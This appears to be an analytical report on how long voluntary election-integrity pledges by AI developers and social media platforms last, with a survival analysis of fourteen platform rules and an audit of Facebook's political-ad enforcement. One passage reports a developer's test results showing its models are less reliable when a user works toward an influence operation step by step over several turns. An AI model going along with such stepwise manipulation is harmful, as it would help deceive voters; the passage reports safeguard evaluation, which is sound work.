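# How long voluntary election pledges by AI developers last, judged by the record of social media platforms

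## What AI developers pledged about elections

Since 2023, the companies that build generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) have publicly promised, individually or jointly, to keep people from using it to deceive voters. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, or pledges, meaning that no law requires them and they carry no set penalty if a company breaks them.

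A company can easily make such a promise and quietly drop it, so the question for voters and election officials is whether a promise made before one election still holds at the next. AI developers have been through only one full US cycle, from the 2024 presidential election to the November 2026 midterms, which is too little to settle the question. Social media platforms have made similar promises since the 2016 US election, and their record is long enough to show which ones they kept.

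### From the White House to the 2026 midterms

The first joint pledge had little to do with elections. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made several promises to the Biden administration, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a public archive of AI policy documents. The one relevant to voters was to develop watermarks or similar signals so that people could tell when audio or images came from AI. It applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies also set an unusual term for the promises, which they intended to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023).

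Microsoft announced its election plan on 7 November 2023, according to the list of posts in its *Defending Democracy Program*, and Meta and Google published theirs before the end of the year. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary.

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders, 20 companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections (the Munich accord). The number of signatories later reached 27. They made eight commitments on matters such as detection and public education. The accord defined deceptive content as AI-generated audio, video and images that fake candidates or election officials, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. It did not cover text, which the Brennan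 Center (2024), a law and policy institute in New York, criticised at the time. The omission matters for a signatory like Anthropic, whose Claude models generate text but not pictures or sound.

The signatories' promises were unclear from the start. In *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, O'Brien and Swenson (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the companies were not committing to ban or remove deepfakes. The Brennan Center, however, counted removal "when needed" among the pledges. The companies had agreed to "seeking to appropriately address" such content, which could mean either. The accord did not require them to report progress or meet benchmarks. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the loose terms, saying that each company rightly had its own content policies and that nobody was trying to impose a straitjacket.

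Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to check whether the signatories were keeping the accord. On 14 May 2024 he sent them nine questions and gave them ten days to answer. He wrote that the accord's impact would be measured in the "efficacy – and durability" of what the companies did, in a letter published in *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2024). Nineteen of the 24 companies he had written to replied, according to *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (Washington Technology, 2024), and he released the letters in August.

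In February 2025, Just Security noted in *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity* that the accord's one-year term was running out and urged the companies to replace it with something more lasting.

Warner's 2024 letter had asked companies how they were keeping a promise, but his next, of 16 March 2026, listed measures he wanted them to adopt and invited a new public commitment. Only nine of the 17 companies that received it had signed the accord; the non-signatories included xAI, Midjourney and Reddit. Warner wrote that voluntary efforts were "some of the only meaningful interventions" available before the midterms, and no substitute for federal legislation (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, 2026). MeriTalk reported that two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, sent a letter on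 13 May giving seven AI companies 30 days to explain their plans.

Anthropic published its plan for the 2026 midterms on 24 April. OpenAI published its plan on 27 May, going by the date in Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026), and added to it on 20 October, two weeks before the vote. Google published its plan on 9 September. Bernard (2026) compared the companies in June in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* and found no updated plan from Microsoft, no clear election policy at xAI, and a statement from Meta that left out safeguards for its own AI models. Bernard also noted that several companies had published late in 2024, so a gap in June was weak evidence that a company had dropped its promise.

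AI developers have continued to make voluntary pledges since the accord ended. At the end of September 2026, six companies signed a White House pledge on the safety of the most advanced models. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the pledge as a continuation of self-regulation.

### Kinds of pledge

Companies use the word "commitment" for promises that end in quite different ways, and much confusion about whether a developer kept its word comes from treating them as the same.

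The joint Munich accord had "2024 Elections" in its title and a term of one year, so a signatory that stopped all its election work in March 2025 broke no promise. Critics could fault such a company only for going against the spirit of the accord.

An AI developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. According to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude for deceptive political campaigns or for spreading misleading information about voting, among other things. Such rules have no end date, but the company can change them at any time.

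Other promises concern safeguards that developers build into their models or products. According to the October update in OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now responds to requests for pictures of election interference with cartoon-like illustrations instead of images that could pass for photographs. Such a safeguard acts on every request without waiting for anyone to report a violation. But developers replace their models often, and each replacement could weaken or remove the safeguard without any change in written policy.

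Labels on generated media can outlast a developer's pledge because they travel with the file. These labels, called provenance signals, are information attached to or hidden in a file that shows where it came from. The two in wide use are C2PA, an industry standard for signed metadata attached to the file, and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark embedded in the image itself. OpenAI already used C2PA and announced in May 2026 that it would add SynthID. A label applied in 2024 can still be there in 2028 if nobody has removed it, whatever the developer has decided since.

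Lastly, some companies run services for a single election season. Before the midterms, OpenAI added live vote counts from the Associated Press to ChatGPT, along with registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects such information with election officials. These services end with the season, and the company must decide each time whether to offer them again. Some companies renew them repeatedly. Google has worked with Democracy Works since 2018, according to the nonprofit's *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). Perplexity, the AI search company, opened an election hub in November 2024 using the same two suppliers as OpenAI, but Bernard found it inactive in June 2026.

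Some promises fit more than one of these kinds. OpenAI's refusal to run political advertisements looks like a standing rule, but the company limited it to "this cycle" when it announced it in May 2026.

### Durability, enforcement gap and retrenchment

A pledge's durability is how long it stays in force and is acted on, counted from the day the company made it, so a rule that remains on a website after the staff who enforced it have left no longer counts. In February 2024, Anthropic planned to send Claude's American users to TurboVote, a Democracy Works site, when they asked about voting (SiliconANGLE, 2024). In April 2026, it announced a banner pointing to the same site for the midterms. The pledge had lasted 26 months, into a second national election, when Anthropic renewed it.

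The enforcement gap is the difference between what a company forbids in its published rules and what it acts against. Anthropic's own tests give a rough idea of the gap at one company. Anthropic forbids influence operations, meaning coordinated efforts to manipulate opinion through fake personas or fabricated content. When it simulated such operations over several turns of conversation, its models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time. On a separate set of 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, the same models scored 99.8% and 100%. The gap seems to appear when a user works towards a forbidden goal step by step. These figures do not measure the gap in daily use, since Anthropic adds monitoring and further instructions once a model is public, and real manipulators may be more inventive than simulated ones.

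Retrenchment is the withdrawal, narrowing or unannounced lapse of an earlier rule, team or tool. In December 2023 Google announced that its Gemini chatbot would restrict its answers to election questions. By August 2024 Google was applying similar restrictions to other AI products, including AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. Bernard found in June 2026 that Gemini was answering election questions again. In September Google's vice-president for trust and safety announced that Gemini and AI Overviews would supply polling places and live results from the nonprofit and the news agency that OpenAI also used (Richardson, 2026, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*).

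Google withdrew a safeguard, and voters may be better off if the answers are right. Retrenchment means that a company took back an earlier promise. Separate evidence is needed to judge whether doing so caused any harm.

### Five levels of verifiability

Verifiability is how far people outside the company can check whether it keeps a pledge. It runs from almost nothing to a formal inspection:

1. Public statement. Outsiders can read the promise and notice when the company rewrites it. OpenAI's assurance that its detection and enforcement systems have improved since 2024 is at this level, because the company gave no figures with it.
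2. Self-report. The company describes what it did, choosing its own measures. The replies to Warner are of this kind. Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, described the company's research on provenance, and Microsoft wrote that its most popular consumer image tools attach C2PA credentials to every picture. Anthropic's test scores are self-reports too, though more useful ones, since a reader can compare them with next year's.
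3. Test by outsiders. Anyone with an account can put questions to the product and record what comes back. Just Security cited research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, in which leading chatbots gave incorrect information on more than a third of election questions. A test like this catches a bad answer. It cannot show what the company does about customers who abuse the product.
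4. Access to data. Researchers see records of how people use a product and how the company enforces its rules. Platforms once gave more of this than they do now: Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow public posts, and X raised the price of its data beyond what most could pay.
5. Audit or legal penalty. An independent inspector examines the company, or a regulator can punish it. The EU's Digital Services Act works this way for very large platforms, which must assess and reduce risks to society, elections included.

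The Munich accord's promise of transparency to the public required no more than the first two levels. In 2024 the Brennan Center called for monthly reports on the amount of AI content removed, the number of staff doing this work and the languages they spoke. These would still have been self-reports, but outsiders could have tracked the numbers from month to month and challenged them.

Pledges that nobody can check will also look more durable than they are. If the only evidence for a pledge is a page on the company's website, the pledge appears to last as long as the page does, even if the company stopped keeping it earlier.

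### Why compare them with social media platforms

Forecasters with few direct cases look for a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes help to estimate the new one. Platforms are the obvious choice here because they made the same kinds of promise. Before the 2022 midterms, Meta (2022) promised to prohibit advertisements that encouraged people not to vote or that questioned the legitimacy of the election. The same year, in *How we’re supporting the 2022 U.S. midterm elections*, Google promised to show primary dates at the top of search results and to limit the spread of election misinformation on YouTube. The promise about dates is close to what AI developers offered in 2026, with a chatbot in place of the search page.

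Platforms and AI developers have also faced similar pressure from legislators and civil society groups, with little US law behind it, and by 2026 they often received the same letters. Warner addressed both in March, as did the organisations that signed Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026) in June.

Several companies that made election pledges about AI also run social media platforms. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn), TikTok and X. Google, for example, already has a history of promises about YouTube when it makes an election promise about Gemini.

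AI developers may not behave as platforms did. Platforms mostly police what their users post, whereas developers are answerable for what their own models produce, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no platform history to judge. The companies are few and watch each other, so five platforms dropping a rule in the same year may amount to one event rather than five. The comparison is an assumption to be tested against what AI developers have done since 2024.

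## How long platform election rules lasted

The first step in testing that comparison is to find when each platform adopted an election rule and when, if ever, it dropped the rule. The fullest list is the *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a month-by-month timeline kept by Pitt Cyber, the University of Pittsburgh's institute for cyber law, policy and security. It covers Facebook, Twitter (called X since July 2023), YouTube, TikTok and two smaller networks from 2016 onwards.

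Silva and Schwanke (2024) built the timeline in *Tracking Social Media Platforms' Fluctuating Approaches to US Elections* from company blogs, press releases, news coverage and testimony to Congress. They left out research exposing changes that the companies had not acknowledged. A rule that a company dropped without announcing it may therefore still appear to be in force, so the lifetimes below are more likely to be too long than too short.

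### Choosing the rules

The timeline includes layoffs, account suspensions and one-off decisions as well as standing rules. This section counts only rules and tools that applied to US users, had a known start and were introduced without an end date. Each also had to cover one of four subjects: how and when to vote, who won, political advertising, or helping users find reliable information or flag false claims. Each company gets at most one entry per subject, the best documented one, so that companies with many small rules don't dominate the results.

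This section excludes several well-known measures because the companies announced them as temporary. Google stopped running election ads when the polls closed in 2020, and Facebook paused them for a week after the vote. Google froze political ads again from 14 January to 22 February 2021, after the attack on the Capitol. Meta's block on new political ads in the last week of a campaign is a borderline case, since it applies for a week at a time. This section includes it because Meta introduced it in September 2020 and used it again in 2024, so it looks more like a standing rule than an emergency measure.

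The comparison covers fourteen rules from four companies on four subjects. One rule per company on each subject would make sixteen, but TikTok has only two with usable dates. A rule ends when the company announces that it will stop applying it or rewords it to allow what it had forbidden. A rule that the company only narrowed counts as standing. The lifetime of a standing rule runs to the latest month with evidence that it was in force, and a plus sign marks that lifetime as a minimum.

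| Rule or tool | Company | Subject | Start | End, or latest evidence | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on misleading claims about results | Twitter/X | Who won | Sept 2020 | Ended Jan 2022 | 16 |
| Button for reporting election misinformation | Twitter/X | Help for users | 2022 | Ended Sept 2023 | 20 at most |
| Ban on ads calling a past election stolen | Meta | Who won | Sept 2020 | Ended Nov 2022 | 26 |
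| Removal of fraud claims about the 2020 election | YouTube | Who won | 9 Dec 2020 | Ended 2 June 2023 | 30 |
| Ban on political ads | Twitter/X | Advertising | 22 Nov 2019 | Ended 3 Jan 2023 | 37 |
| Block on new political ads in the final week | Meta | Advertising | Sept 2020 | In force Nov 2024 | 50+ |
| Ban on political ads | TikTok | Advertising | Oct 2019 | In force Aug 2024 | 58+ |
| Voting information panels | YouTube | Help for users | Sept 2020 | In force June 2026 | 69+ |
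| Disclosure and public archive of election ads | YouTube (Google) | Advertising | By Oct 2020 | In force Sept 2026 | 71+ |
| Ban on false voting information | Twitter/X | How to vote | May 2020 | In force June 2026 | 73+ |
| Ban on false voting information | TikTok | How to vote | By July 2020 | In force Aug 2026 (ads) | 73+ |
| Ban on false voting information | YouTube | How to vote | By Feb 2020 | In force Sept 2026 | 79+ |
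| Ban on false voting information | Meta | How to vote | Oct 2018 | In force July 2025 | 81+ |
| Fact-checking by outside organisations in the US | Meta | Help for users | Dec 2016 | Ended Jan 2025 | 97 |

### Six rules that ended

Twitter gave up three of its four rules. It stopped taking political ads on 22 November 2019, with exceptions such as ads that encouraged voter registration, according to CBS News' *Twitter announces ban on all political ads*. On 3 January 2023, a little over two months after Elon Musk bought the company, it relaxed the ban for "cause-based ads" and said it would later allow a wider range of political ads, according to the Associated Press's *Elon Musk says Twitter will ease ban on political advertising* (2023). In August 2023 X began accepting political ads generally, starting in the US. The ban lasted 37 months, or 45 if its end is dated to August.

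The duration of Twitter's rule on election results is the hardest to determine, because the company dropped the rule, restored it and dropped it again. In September 2020 Twitter extended its election policy to cover posts that declared victory before officials had verified the results or urged unlawful action against a peaceful transfer of power, according to ITPro's *Twitter expands civic integrity policy ahead of US election*. In January 2022 it announced that it would no longer act against false claims about the 2020 result. It had stopped doing so months earlier, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *The tech platforms have surrendered in the fight over election-related misinformation* (2023).

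Twitter began enforcing the policy again on 11 August 2022 for the midterms, and it covered misleading claims about outcomes (The Washington Times, 2022). A year later X narrowed it to content that could "intimidate or deceive people into surrendering their right to participate". The table uses January 2022 as the end date because that was the first public withdrawal. Counting to the narrowing in August 2023 would give 35 months instead of 16.

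The third Twitter measure to end was an option for reporting posts as misleading about politics. The company introduced it in 2022 and removed it in September 2023, according to Reuters' *Musk's X disabled feature for reporting electoral misinformation* (2023), so it lasted at most 20 months. X now offers a "Civic Integrity" reporting option, but it is a different tool. It turns a report into a request for a Community Note, which is a comment that other users write and rate.

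Meta's ban on ads that called an election illegitimate began at the end of September 2020, and Meta repeated the promise before the 2022 midterms. Pitt Cyber lists the reversal under November 2022, the month of those midterms, and says Meta changed the policy "quietly". *How Meta, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube plan to address 2024 election misinformation* (Wenn, 2023), a survey for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, still cited the 2022 promise in July 2023 and mentioned no change to it.

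Fact-checking lasted longest of the six. Facebook started it in December 2016, a month after the presidential election. Outside organisations rated posts, and the company showed those they marked false to fewer people. Eleven US organisations, including PolitiFact, took part in July 2023. The programme exempted active politicians. Over the next year Meta let users opt out, then stopped temporarily demoting posts that fact-checkers were still reviewing, but it also extended the programme to Threads, its newest network. Meta announced the end of the programme in January 2025.

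### YouTube's rule on past elections

YouTube's rule about who won is the best documented, because the company announced both its start and its end on its blog. YouTube let people dispute the count while officials were still finalising it, until 8 December 2020. That was the "safe harbor" deadline, by which states settle disputes over their results if they want Congress to accept them. On 9 December YouTube's *Supporting the 2020 U.S. election* announced that the company would remove any video uploaded from then on alleging that widespread fraud or errors had changed the outcome. News coverage and commentary could stay if they gave enough context.

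On 2 June 2023, after two years and tens of thousands of removals, YouTube began again to allow false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 and other past US presidential elections, according to its post *An update on our approach to US election misinformation*. It kept its bans on misleading people about the time, place, means or eligibility requirements for voting, and on false claims that could discourage them from voting, such as claims that postal votes are invalid. The rule on fraud claims was in force for one federal election, the 2022 midterms, and ended 17 months before the next presidential election.

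YouTube reversed the rule in June 2023, after 30 months. Silva and Schwanke put the reversal in June 2022, which would mean the rule lasted only 18 months, though their own tracker gives the correct date. YouTube's post gives the day as "Friday, June 2", which fell on a Friday in 2023 but a Thursday in 2022, and describes the 2024 campaigns as well underway.

The start date is slightly less certain. The 2020 post describes the new removals as consistent with an existing ban on such claims about historical presidential elections, but the 2023 post dates the provision on past elections to December 2020. If the older ban was already in force, the general rule lasted somewhat longer than 30 months.

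YouTube kept the rule for some elections outside the US. An older version of its *Elections misinformation policies*, written after the June 2023 change, still barred false claims about the 2021 German federal election and the Brazilian presidential elections of 2014, 2018 and 2022. YouTube deleted the explicit prohibition on 28 August 2025. Duong (2025) recorded in *YouTube allows claims of fraud in Brazilian elections*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, that Brazil's presidential election was by then the last remaining example in the guideline. Brazil was due to elect its next president on 4 October 2026. The prohibition had lasted 57 months from December 2020, nearly twice as long as it did in the US.

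On 23 September 2025, YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told the House Judiciary Committee that YouTube would give a way back to creators banned under election and COVID-19 rules no longer in effect, according to the Associated Press's *YouTube to start bringing back creators banned for COVID-19 and election misinformation* (2025). Bloomberg's *YouTubers Banned Over Covid, Election Misinfo May Soon Return* (2025) reports that the scheme opened on 9 October.

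When YouTube launched the scheme, it said that banned creators could apply only once a year had passed since their ban. Those who succeeded would get a new channel without their old subscribers, though they could upload their old videos again if the current rules allowed them. A creator banned in January 2021 would have waited four years and nine months to apply. In August 2026 YouTube still called the scheme a gradual pilot and was not offering it to everyone who qualified.

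### Eight rules still standing

All four companies kept their bans on false information about how to vote, and evidence from 2026 supports this for three of them.

YouTube's rule is the best documented. The Express Tribune's *YouTube details how it will tackle misleading election content* reported that in February 2020 the company said its rules prohibited telling viewers an incorrect voting date. Tubefilter's *YouTube Emphasizes Its Ban On Birtherism, Deepfakes As 2020 Election Gets Underway* (2020) dates that statement to 3 February, the day of the Iowa caucuses, and presents it as a reminder of existing guidelines, so the rule is older than the table suggests. Richardson confirmed in September 2026 that YouTube still prohibits content that misleads voters about how, when and where to vote.

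The wording has become softer, though. In the older version, a channel with three strikes in 90 days "will be terminated", while in a March 2026 copy it "may be terminated". YouTube also widened the exceptions, which now include campaign speeches and other content in the public interest. It dropped several examples of banned claims: that non-citizen voting has decided past elections, that a postal ballot's envelope shows the voter's party, and that hackers have changed votes on Brazilian voting machines. The policy still lists a false voting date as an example of a banned claim.

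X has also rewritten its rule. Its *Civic Integrity* (2025), dated November 2025 and still posted in June 2026, forbids misleading information about how to take part, false claims meant to keep people from voting, and intimidation. Enforcement changed more than the prohibitions did. Sifaoui (2025), in *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy*, compared the versions for Open Terms Archive and found that X had replaced its general statement that it would label violating posts and restrict their reach. Community Notes are now the main remedy, and X reserves its own label for "critical escalations". That label confines a post to its author's profile and limits likes, replies and reposts.

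The latest evidence for Meta is *Social Media Policies*, a July 2025 list from the election-protection nonprofit States United. It describes Meta as prohibiting false information about election dates, locations, times, eligibility and methods of voting. TikTok was already removing election misinformation in the second half of 2020, when it took down 347,225 videos for election misinformation and manipulated media, according to Wenn. In August 2026 TikTok still barred ads with false information about how, when and where to vote, but the latest evidence that the ban also applied to ordinary videos is Wenn's survey of July 2023.

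TikTok's ban on political ads probably still stands, but there is less evidence for it after 2024. Silva and Schwanke date the ban to 2019, and Pitt Cyber lists it as in force in August 2024. In 2026, TikTok's ad rules referred advertisers to a separate policy with "strict restrictions" on political content, which is consistent with a ban but doesn't confirm one. The latest evidence of Meta's final-week block is from the 2024 election, when Meta first extended it for several days after the polls closed and then ended the extension on 7 November. Because it is unclear whether either rule was still in force in 2026, both are counted as lasting only until 2024.

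The other two rules still in force are Google's. By October 2020 YouTube required every election ad to disclose who paid for it and published the data, and Richardson described the same arrangement in September 2026. YouTube said in June 2026 that it still offered voting information panels, which appear above search results when someone looks up how to vote.

Since mid-November 2023, Google has required election advertisers to disclose synthetic images, audio or video of realistic people or events, according to its *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023). This newer rule is not in the table, which lists only one rule per subject. In September 2026 it was 34 months old and had outlasted YouTube's rule on fraud claims.

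### Estimating survival

An average of the rules that ended would mislead. Their median lifetime is 28 months, but this leaves out the eight whose lifetimes are still running, and all eight have already passed 28 months. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the usual remedy in 1958. At each lifetime at which a rule ended, one works out what share of the rules that had lasted that long got past it, and then multiplies the shares together:

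S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n)

Here S(t) is the estimated share of rules that last longer than t months. The product includes every lifetime up to t at which a rule ended. For each of these lifetimes, n is the number of rules known to have lasted at least that long, and d is the number that ended at that age. A rule still standing, which statisticians call censored, counts in n until the last month with evidence of it, and then drops out without lowering S.

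| Month | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 0.86 |
| 26 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 0.71 |
| 37 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.64 |
| 97 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Twitter's rule on results is the first of the fourteen rules to end, at month 16, which lowers the estimated share of rules lasting beyond that point to 13/14. The next four endings lower the estimate to 9/14, or 0.64. It stays there between months 50 and 81, as the eight rules still in force leave the count one after another. By month 97 only Meta's fact-checking programme is left in the count, and the estimate falls to zero when it ends.

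The median lifetime, the first month at which S is one half or less, is 97 months, a little over eight years. This figure depends on a single programme and deserves little trust. If Meta's ban on false voting information was still in force in November 2026, it had also lasted 97 months, and the last step would take S down to 0.32 instead of zero. The 95% confidence interval for the median, calculated with Greenwood's formula on a log-log scale, starts at 26 months and has no upper limit.

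The estimates at fixed times are more useful. About 86% of rules (interval 54% to 96%) lasted longer than 24 months, the time between federal elections. About 64% (interval 34% to 83%) lasted longer than 48 months, the time between presidential elections.

The table depends on several judgment calls. Using the later end date for Twitter's rule on results leaves the 64% unchanged, because the rule still ended before month 48. Treating X's November 2025 rewrite as the end of its voting rule, at 66 months, lowers the long-run share to 55%. The limit of one rule per subject excluded two other measures that Twitter dropped: an archive of political ads, which it closed in January 2021, and labels on state media accounts, which it removed in April 2023. Both lasted three years or less, and including them would lower the 64% to 56%.

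A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the fourteen rules are independent, and they are not. Five of the six endings fell within 20 months, from January 2022 to September 2023. Three of the six were at Twitter, two of them after Musk bought it. When one company is left out at a time, the share lasting past 48 months rises to 80% without Twitter, falls to 58% without TikTok, and is 60% without either Meta or YouTube alone. Fourteen rules from four companies that watch each other provide much less information than fourteen independent cases would, so the true uncertainty is wider than the intervals above.

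None of the six endings came in the nine months before a federal general election. Four came within the ten months after one, in addition to Meta's reversal in the month of the 2022 midterms. Someone who checks a platform's rules each October would therefore find most of them in place and could miss a withdrawal soon afterwards. Several rules were still in place between June and September 2026, ahead of the midterms of 3 November, but this gives little assurance that they will remain in 2027.

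### Voting dates and vote counts

A rule's subject predicts whether it survived better than its age or owner does. All three rules about who won have ended, after a median of 26 months, while all four rules about how to vote are still in place. If the three endings had been distributed at random among the seven rules, the chance of all three being rules about who won would be one in 35. The companies influence each other, however, so the evidence is weaker than those odds imply. The survival of all four voting rules is also compatible, at the 95% level, with a long-run failure rate as high as 53%.

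The same pattern appears within each company, which strengthens the case. In a single blog post, YouTube dropped its rules on claims about past election results and kept its rules on voting. Twitter did much the same in January 2022, when it stopped acting on claims about the 2020 result but, according to CJR, said it was still enforcing its rules on when, where and how to vote. Meta allowed ads calling the 2020 election stolen and a year later was still updating its rules on voter interference. Any changes in ownership, budgets or political pressure at these companies applied to both kinds of rule at once, yet the companies dropped only one kind.

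The companies adopted all three rules about results between September and December 2020, around a disputed election, so these may have been emergency rules. But other rules from that period lasted for years. Meta's final-week ad block and YouTube's voting panels also date from September 2020, and they lasted at least 50 and 69 months, respectively.

TikTok is the main counterexample. Its ad rules in August 2026 forbade false claims about voting dates and the final results of an election, including false allegations of voter fraud. X also kept a similar rule for paid posts. When it reopened political advertising in 2023, it barred promoted content meant to undermine public confidence in an election. Both rules apply to advertising, which the companies review and sell. No company in the table has a dated rule on election results for ordinary posts that is still in force.

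The pattern may extend beyond the two subjects. Five of the fourteen rules and tools needed somebody to judge whether a politically contested claim was true, and all five ended. They were the three on results, X's reporting button and Meta's fact-checking. Of the other nine, only Twitter's ad ban ended. Most of those nine compare a post with an official fact, such as the date of an election, or set conditions for advertisers. This grouping was made after the outcomes were known, so it needs a test on other rules before anyone relies on it.

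The boundary between the two kinds of rule also moves. False claims that non-citizens decided an election are partly about who may vote and partly about who won. YouTube once listed them as voter suppression, and they are among the examples it later deleted. Its voter suppression rule kept the ban on false dates but lost the part closest to the dispute over results.

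## How well platform rules were enforced, and who could measure it

A company can keep a rule in writing but stop enforcing it, so the lifetimes in the previous section may overstate how long the rules lasted in practice. TikTok's ban on political ads stood for at least 58 months, but in October 2022, three years after the ban began, TikTok approved 18 of 20 test ads that made false claims about the US midterms. Outsiders can measure enforcement only with the company's records or their own experiments, and since 2021 they have lost access to many of those records.

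### From a written rule to action

To enforce a rule, a platform detects a post or ad that may break it, reviews the post or ad, decides what to do, and hears any appeal from the person who posted it. These steps are clearest for Facebook's political ads, because *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) traced them.

A political advertiser on Facebook must confirm its identity and location, declare the ad as political and name whoever paid for it. Facebook then reviews every ad before it runs, mostly with software and sometimes with human reviewers. An undeclared political ad that Facebook catches at this point never appears and leaves no public record. If an undeclared ad gets through, software or a user's report can flag it later. Facebook then takes it down and adds it to a public archive, the Ad Library, with a note that it ran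 without a disclaimer.

Enforcement can fail at detection, when the software misses an ad or flags the wrong one, or at review, when the rule is too vague for people to apply consistently. Three of the researchers judged 300 ads that Facebook had flagged as political, following Facebook's own definition as closely as they could, and couldn't agree on 23% of them. One hard case was a property listing that happened to show a candidate's yard sign.

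Enforcement varies by company and by speaker. In January 2022 YouTube removed a campaign ad in which Billy Long, a Missouri congressman running for the Senate, said that Democrats had rigged the 2020 election. The same ad stayed up on his campaign's Facebook page.

Written exceptions give companies further discretion over enforcement. Meta may keep up a post that breaks its rules if it considers the post newsworthy, but it doesn't clearly define the term. Politicians' posts accounted for 13% of the exceptions it granted between June 2022 and June 2023, according to *US Election Platform Preparedness* (Frances-Wright, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group on extremism and disinformation. Meta and X disclose when they make such exceptions, while YouTube and TikTok disclose much less.

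A decision also has to have consequences for the offender. Le Pochat and colleagues followed the 75 pages with the most flagged ads, and all 75 kept advertising. Only 22 declared more of their ads afterwards, and 12 of those soon went back to declaring fewer.

### Twitter's unannounced lapse

Under its civic integrity policy, Twitter labelled false claims about the 2020 election result and suspended people who made them. In January 2022 a spokesperson, Elizabeth Busby, disclosed to CNN that the company had not applied the policy to those claims "since March 2021" (Dale, *Twitter says it has quit taking action against lies about the 2020 election*, 2022).

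Nobody could have learned this from the policy, which still promised to label or remove misleading claims intended to undermine confidence in an election, including unverified claims of rigging, and made no exception for 2020. Busby said the policy was designed for use while an election was under way, and that The New York Times had reported the change in June 2021. But that article had described Twitter as loosening its enforcement while still working against false claims, whereas Busby was now describing no enforcement at all.

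Jesse Lehrich, co-founder of the advocacy group Accountable Tech, praised Twitter in 2021 for a new version of the policy that penalised repeat offenders. He later told CNN that Twitter had stopped enforcing it two months later "and told nobody".

The previous section dated the end of this rule to January 2022, 16 months after it began. If the rule instead ended in the month when Twitter stopped acting on it, it lasted six months, the shortest of the fourteen. The estimated shares of rules surviving 24 and 48 months don't change, because the rule lasted less than 24 months by either measure.

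One sign of the lapse was that from mid-2021 Donald Trump's spokesperson, Liz Harrington, freely posted his statements calling the election stolen. But a single unlabelled post may only mean that a reviewer missed it, and an observer would need totals to tell a lapse from a mistake. Twitter published such a total in November 2020, saying it had labelled about 300,000 tweets between 27 October and 11 November, or nearly 19,000 a day, according to MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020). Regular counts of this kind would have revealed the change within weeks.

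A later promise also seems to have gone largely unenforced. In May 2023 Elon Musk told CNBC that tweets falsely claiming the 2020 election was stolen would be corrected. The same week, according to CJR, the Associated Press found that tweets amplifying the claims had thousands of shares and "no visible enforcement".

### Facebook's detection of political ads

Le Pochat and colleagues, computer scientists at KU Leuven in Belgium and New York University, measured enforcement on a larger scale than any outsider had before. They tracked 215,030 Facebook pages that had each run at least one political ad. From July 2020 to February 2021, their software copied the pages' active ads about once a day, then checked 14 days after first seeing each ad whether Facebook had flagged it. They collected 33.8 million ads, 4.2 million of them marked as political. They missed about a quarter of the political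 ads, partly because Facebook's Ad Library loaded at most 7,800 ads for one page at a time.

Facebook flagged 72,678 undeclared ads within the 14 days. The researchers reviewed a sample of 300, all from US advertisers, and agreed that 55% were not political. At that rate, Facebook would have flagged about 40,191 ads by mistake and 32,487 correctly.

Missed ads were harder to count, because someone has to decide which ads are political. The team avoided this problem by using only pages that clearly belonged to politicians, parties or campaigns, identified from sources such as campaign finance records and the category each page had chosen for itself. Facebook requires these advertisers to declare every ad they run, so any undeclared ad that Facebook had not flagged was a miss, whatever its content. The team found 116,963 missed ads, 61% more than the number Facebook had flagged.

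Two standard measures summarise the result. Precision is the share of flagged ads that really were political, and recall is the share of undeclared political ads that Facebook flagged:

precision = 32,487 / 72,678 = 0.45

recall = 32,487 / (32,487 + 116,963) = 0.22

Both figures probably overstate Facebook's performance. The precision figure counts the 23% of ads on which the researchers disagreed as correct detections, and without them it would fall to 0.22. The recall figure leaves out undeclared political ads from charities, advocacy groups and other pages that are not plainly political.

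The audit measured only how Facebook enforced its rules on ads that had already started running, though. Facebook said that between 1 March and election day in 2020 it had rejected about 3.3 million ads aimed at the US before they ran, because the advertisers had not completed its authorisation process. Outsiders can't check that number or tell how many of the rejections were repeat submissions of the same ad.

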